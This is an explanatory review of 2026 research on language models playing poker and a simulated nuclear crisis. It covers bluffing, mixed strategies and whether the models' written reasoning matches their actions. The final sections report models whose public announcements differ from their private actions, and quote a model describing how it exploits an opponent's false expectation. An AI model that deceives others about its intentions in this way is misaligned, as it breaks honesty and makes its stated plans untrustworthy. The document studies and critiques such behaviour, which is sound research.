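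A model that learns only the most common action in each situation can lose heavily. In Kuhn's game, Ben should usually check with a 1 and usually fold a 2 to a bet. If he always did both, Ann could bluff with every 1 and, on average, win a sixth of a chip per hand instead of losing to him.

Language models can use action frequencies when given them. Wang and colleagues took more than 250 million decisions from a *solver*, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies, and condensed them into short written rules. They gave these rules to models in eight configurations and asked for the probability of each action. With the rules, the average gap between the models' probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and agreement on the most likely action rose from 57 to 76 per cent. However, the solver used its own answer for each hand to select the relevant rule. The models never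 saw that answer, but they would not have this help with selecting rules in a real game.

### Playing against programs and each other

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (February 2026), Dai, Lin and colleagues matched eight language models with traditional poker programs for 100 games per pairing. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models. In Leduc hold'em, all eight lost to a regret-minimising program, by between 8 and 114 chips, but GPT-4.1 mini beat two programs that had learned by trial and error, by 41.5 and 60.5 chips. A single hand of Leduc can move 14 chips, so the smallest losses are very weak evidence of a difference in skill. The results in limit hold'em were clearer, as all eight models lost at least 57 chips to a neural-network version of the regret-minimising method.

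A month later, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a harder test. Each played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium. The table shows some of the results, corrected for luck, with two simple strategies for comparison.

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 16.0 |
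| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 |
| Folds whenever it cannot check | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| Bets everything every time | 380.6 |

The top three are too close to rank. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands from ordinary opponents, so a loss of 16 is large, though far smaller than GPT-4's.

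Newer models have done somewhat better. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same program for at least 5,000 hands each. Wizwand's benchmark page, *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), lists losses of 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands for GPT-5.5 and 17.0 for Opus 4.7. With PokerSkill, a rule-based aid, they lost 5.7 and 8.7. The aid lost 13.2 without a language model, so GPT-5.5 and the rules did much better together than either did alone.

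The most recent results come from matches between language models. In *Game Arena* (2026), GPT-5.2 had win rates of 57 to 76 per cent against nine older rivals. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the poker comparison to 28 models and 29,932 matches of 100 hands, with data up to 8 October. It rates GPT-6 Astra at 439, GPT-5.6 Sol at 417, GPT-5.5 at 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 379 on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess. The 60-point gap means GPT-6 Astra should win about 59 per cent of its matches against Fable 5.1. Luck affects a 100-hand match so much that this could reflect a large difference in skill. But the ratings compare the models only with one another, so they would not reveal a mistake that all the models made equally often.

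### Errors that a fixed opponent doesn't punish

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it punishes only some of their errors. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that are always wrong against an equilibrium player, such as calling with a 1 in Kuhn's game, from sound actions taken at the wrong frequency. Their test measures only the first kind of error. As in Kuhn's game, a player loses nothing by bluffing at the wrong rate against an opponent who keeps to equilibrium. The language models could therefore have bluffed far too often or too rarely in many situations without affecting their scores.

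Their play before the first shared cards appeared suggests that an opponent who adapted would win more. When the other player opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An observant opponent could fold to that second raise, just as Ben folds to Ann if she never bluffs. Provost and colleagues also found that the models mixed much less than the solver and seemed to consider only the hand they held, not the rest of their range. Some losses were unrelated to bluffing, because GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

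### How Poker Arena counts a bluff

In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands at the same table. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips and Grok 4 won 3,705. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Max lost between 937 and 2,785 each, and Kimi K2 lost 12,558. Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss were too large for luck to explain easily.

The researchers also scored each model's bluffing. They counted a bet or raise as a bluff if the player made it after the first shared cards appeared and had less than a 35 per cent chance of winning. A second language model then read the player's written reasoning and judged whether it showed awareness that the hand was weak. Grok got the highest score, 0.83 out of 1.

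| What the score rewards | Weight | Grok's result |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs that made everyone fold | 40% | 4 of 6 |
| Bluffs with written awareness of a weak hand | 25% | 6 of 6 |
| Bluffs on boards that suit bluffing | 20% | 5 of 6 |
| Half the rate of weak calls, divided by the rate of bluffs | 15% | 0.955 |

Grok made only six bluffs in 1,000 hands, and Singla and colleagues treat any score based on fewer than twenty bluffs as low-confidence. Four of the six succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent. The last row is also odd because it penalises frequent bluffing. If Grok had bluffed twice as often with the same success rate, its score would have dropped by about 0.07.

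The weak bets counted are possible bluffs. Some come from players who misread a weak hand as a strong one, and others are reasonable for other reasons. With three players left, for example, a 34 per cent chance of winning is slightly more than an equal share. The count also cannot show whether a model bluffs at the right rate, because that requires a comparison with a solver's bluffing frequency in the same situation.

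*Poker Arena* scores mixing separately, but it groups decisions by betting round and seat and ignores the cards, so even Ann's pure strategy in von Neumann's game would earn credit for mixing.

The second model's verdict can help separate deliberate weak bets from misread hands, but recognizing that a hand is weak isn't the same as planning to make a better hand fold. Singla and colleagues say they took the judge from a model family that was not playing, but the judge was GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 was at the table. Grok's own score doesn't depend on a judge from its family, but GPT-5.4's does, which might affect how the two rank against each other.

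One of Grok's bluffs made a worse hand fold. Grok held an ace and an eight, neither of which paired with the shared cards. It wrote that it had nothing and bet twice to make DeepSeek fold. DeepSeek folded a king and a jack. Grok's ace made its hand the better one, and it would have won about 86 per cent of the time if they had turned over the last card without more betting. The play was still a bluff by Ferguson and Ferguson's definition, because Grok expected to lose if DeepSeek called.

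### Does the written reasoning explain the bet?

*Poker Arena* required players to write two or three sentences of strategic analysis with every action. Unsurprisingly, they wrote about how opponents saw them, since their instructions told them to consider it. The text might describe how the model chose its action, or it might only be what a poker player would write next to such a bet.

In an example from Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that folding was best, then raised. Dai and colleagues call this conflict between text and action a *knowing–doing gap*. In *Poker Arena*, a raise like that after the first shared cards could count as an intentional bluff, because the player had described its hand as weak. But the text gives no reason for raising. Larger models were more consistent in Dai and colleagues' tests, but none received a perfect score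 from the model that judged them.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision that three small open models made in five games, including Kuhn's poker and Leduc hold'em. The models were Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B. After each of nearly 1.2 million decisions, the researchers asked the model in a separate request to give probabilities for what the opponent held, without showing it the action it had just taken. They compared these stated beliefs with the beliefs that would be correct against an equilibrium opponent, and compared the model's actions with the best responses to its stated beliefs.

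The models' beliefs were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If Ben held a 2, saw Ann bet in Kuhn's game and still thought a bluff as likely as a value bet, he would be off by 0.25, because the correct probability of a bluff was a quarter. On average, the models' beliefs were less accurate than those of a player who never updated. Their actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random play.

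Part of the reason is that the models often ignored the situation. In Kuhn's game, OLMo took the same action whatever card it held. If that action was a bet, the record would contain a bluff every time it drew a 1. In games where the models usually responded to the situation, Qwen's actions were consistent with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance and Mistral's 17 points more often, but OLMo's were consistent 4 points less often than chance.

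These patterns depended heavily on the instructions. With an earlier version of the prompt, OLMo responded to its card in most cases and Mistral was the one that always ignored it. Adding a little randomness to how the models produced text reduced the number of completely unresponsive cases from 16 to 5 out of 46 but hardly changed the results for beliefs. The prompt for beliefs included an instruction to assume an unexploitable opponent, but the prompt for actions did not, which could explain some of the mismatch. Kingston and colleagues draw no conclusions about larger models or about beliefs a model holds but does not state.

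A model's written reasoning is better evidence of its intention when it predicts what the model will do next. Suppose a model writes that it is betting to make Ben fold. An experimenter could then tell it that Ben never folds, while keeping the cards the same. The model should stop making such bets, and if it kept bluffing, its written reasoning would have been a poor account of its play.

Pluribus mixed its bluffs well enough to beat professionals, though it could not explain them in words. These language models explain bluffs readily, but the best evidence suggests they mix them poorly. Experienced human players fall between the two at mixing, since they bluffed somewhat too often in Van Essen and Wooders' blind-stealing game. The comparison is loose because none of these scores measures how often a language model bluffs in one repeated situation where the correct rate is known. The blind-stealing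 game would be an easy way to measure that.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Poker players can only imply that they are strong. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had language models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis, where they could state an intention and then act differently. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is among the newest now. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

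On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public announcement and a private action from a list of 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side affected knew about the accident.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they announced in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in only 50 per cent. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements.

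Understating an attack is deceptive, but it isn't a bluff, because it makes the player look weaker. Claude acted more like the senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment who told the truth until the key period. GPT-5.2 bluffed more clearly near the end of one game, when it announced a major escalation and took a much milder action. On the next turn it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for empty threats. But the final announcement was true, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

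The models wrote a good deal about what their opponents expected. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) own account of the project, reports that before one escalation Claude wrote, "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and added that it was exploiting the mistake. This is much more direct evidence of a plan to deceive than awareness of a weak poker hand, because Claude identified a false belief, the earlier behaviour that produced it, and the reason for exploiting it. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's failures to act as announced to "poor self-calibration" and missed the possibility that they were deliberate.

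Opponents' forecasts help show whether anyone was misled. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional weapons, but GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign. In another, Gemini's forecast of a nuclear threat was fairly accurate, since GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. Payne counts that forecast as a disastrous error because all-out war followed, but the accident rule had turned the warning into war.

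### What the crisis design leaves open

Payne writes that the models attempted deception spontaneously. Nobody told them to lie, but they gave their announcement and their action separately, and had to judge credibility on every turn. This could have indicated to a model that the announcement and the action were allowed to differ. The models also had to explain any gap between their forecast and their action, which encouraged them to write about strategy.

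It is also unclear how an announcement was supposed to work. As Payne describes the procedure, both sides finish all their choices before either sees the other's, so an announcement can't change the opponent's move on the same turn and can only shape expectations for later turns. Yet one of Payne's main examples of deception by Claude comes from turn 40, the last turn the game allowed. The reasoning Payne quotes for that move explains why Claude escalated beyond what it expected from its opponent, but doesn't mention the announcement.

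The 329 turns gave about 650 actions, but these came from only 21 games, and events within a game affect one another. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. If its six wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, a split that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The deadlines were also part of particular stories, so a more threatening story, rather than the deadline, could have caused the change. No people played the same game, so there is no human rate of broken announcements for comparison.

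A further experiment could separate deception from inconsistency. Researchers would tell half the models that their opponent reads every announcement, and the other half that nobody will read them. If Claude still announced milder actions than it took when told that nobody would read its announcements, the gap would be due to inconsistency, as when the Qwen model recommended a fold and then raised.
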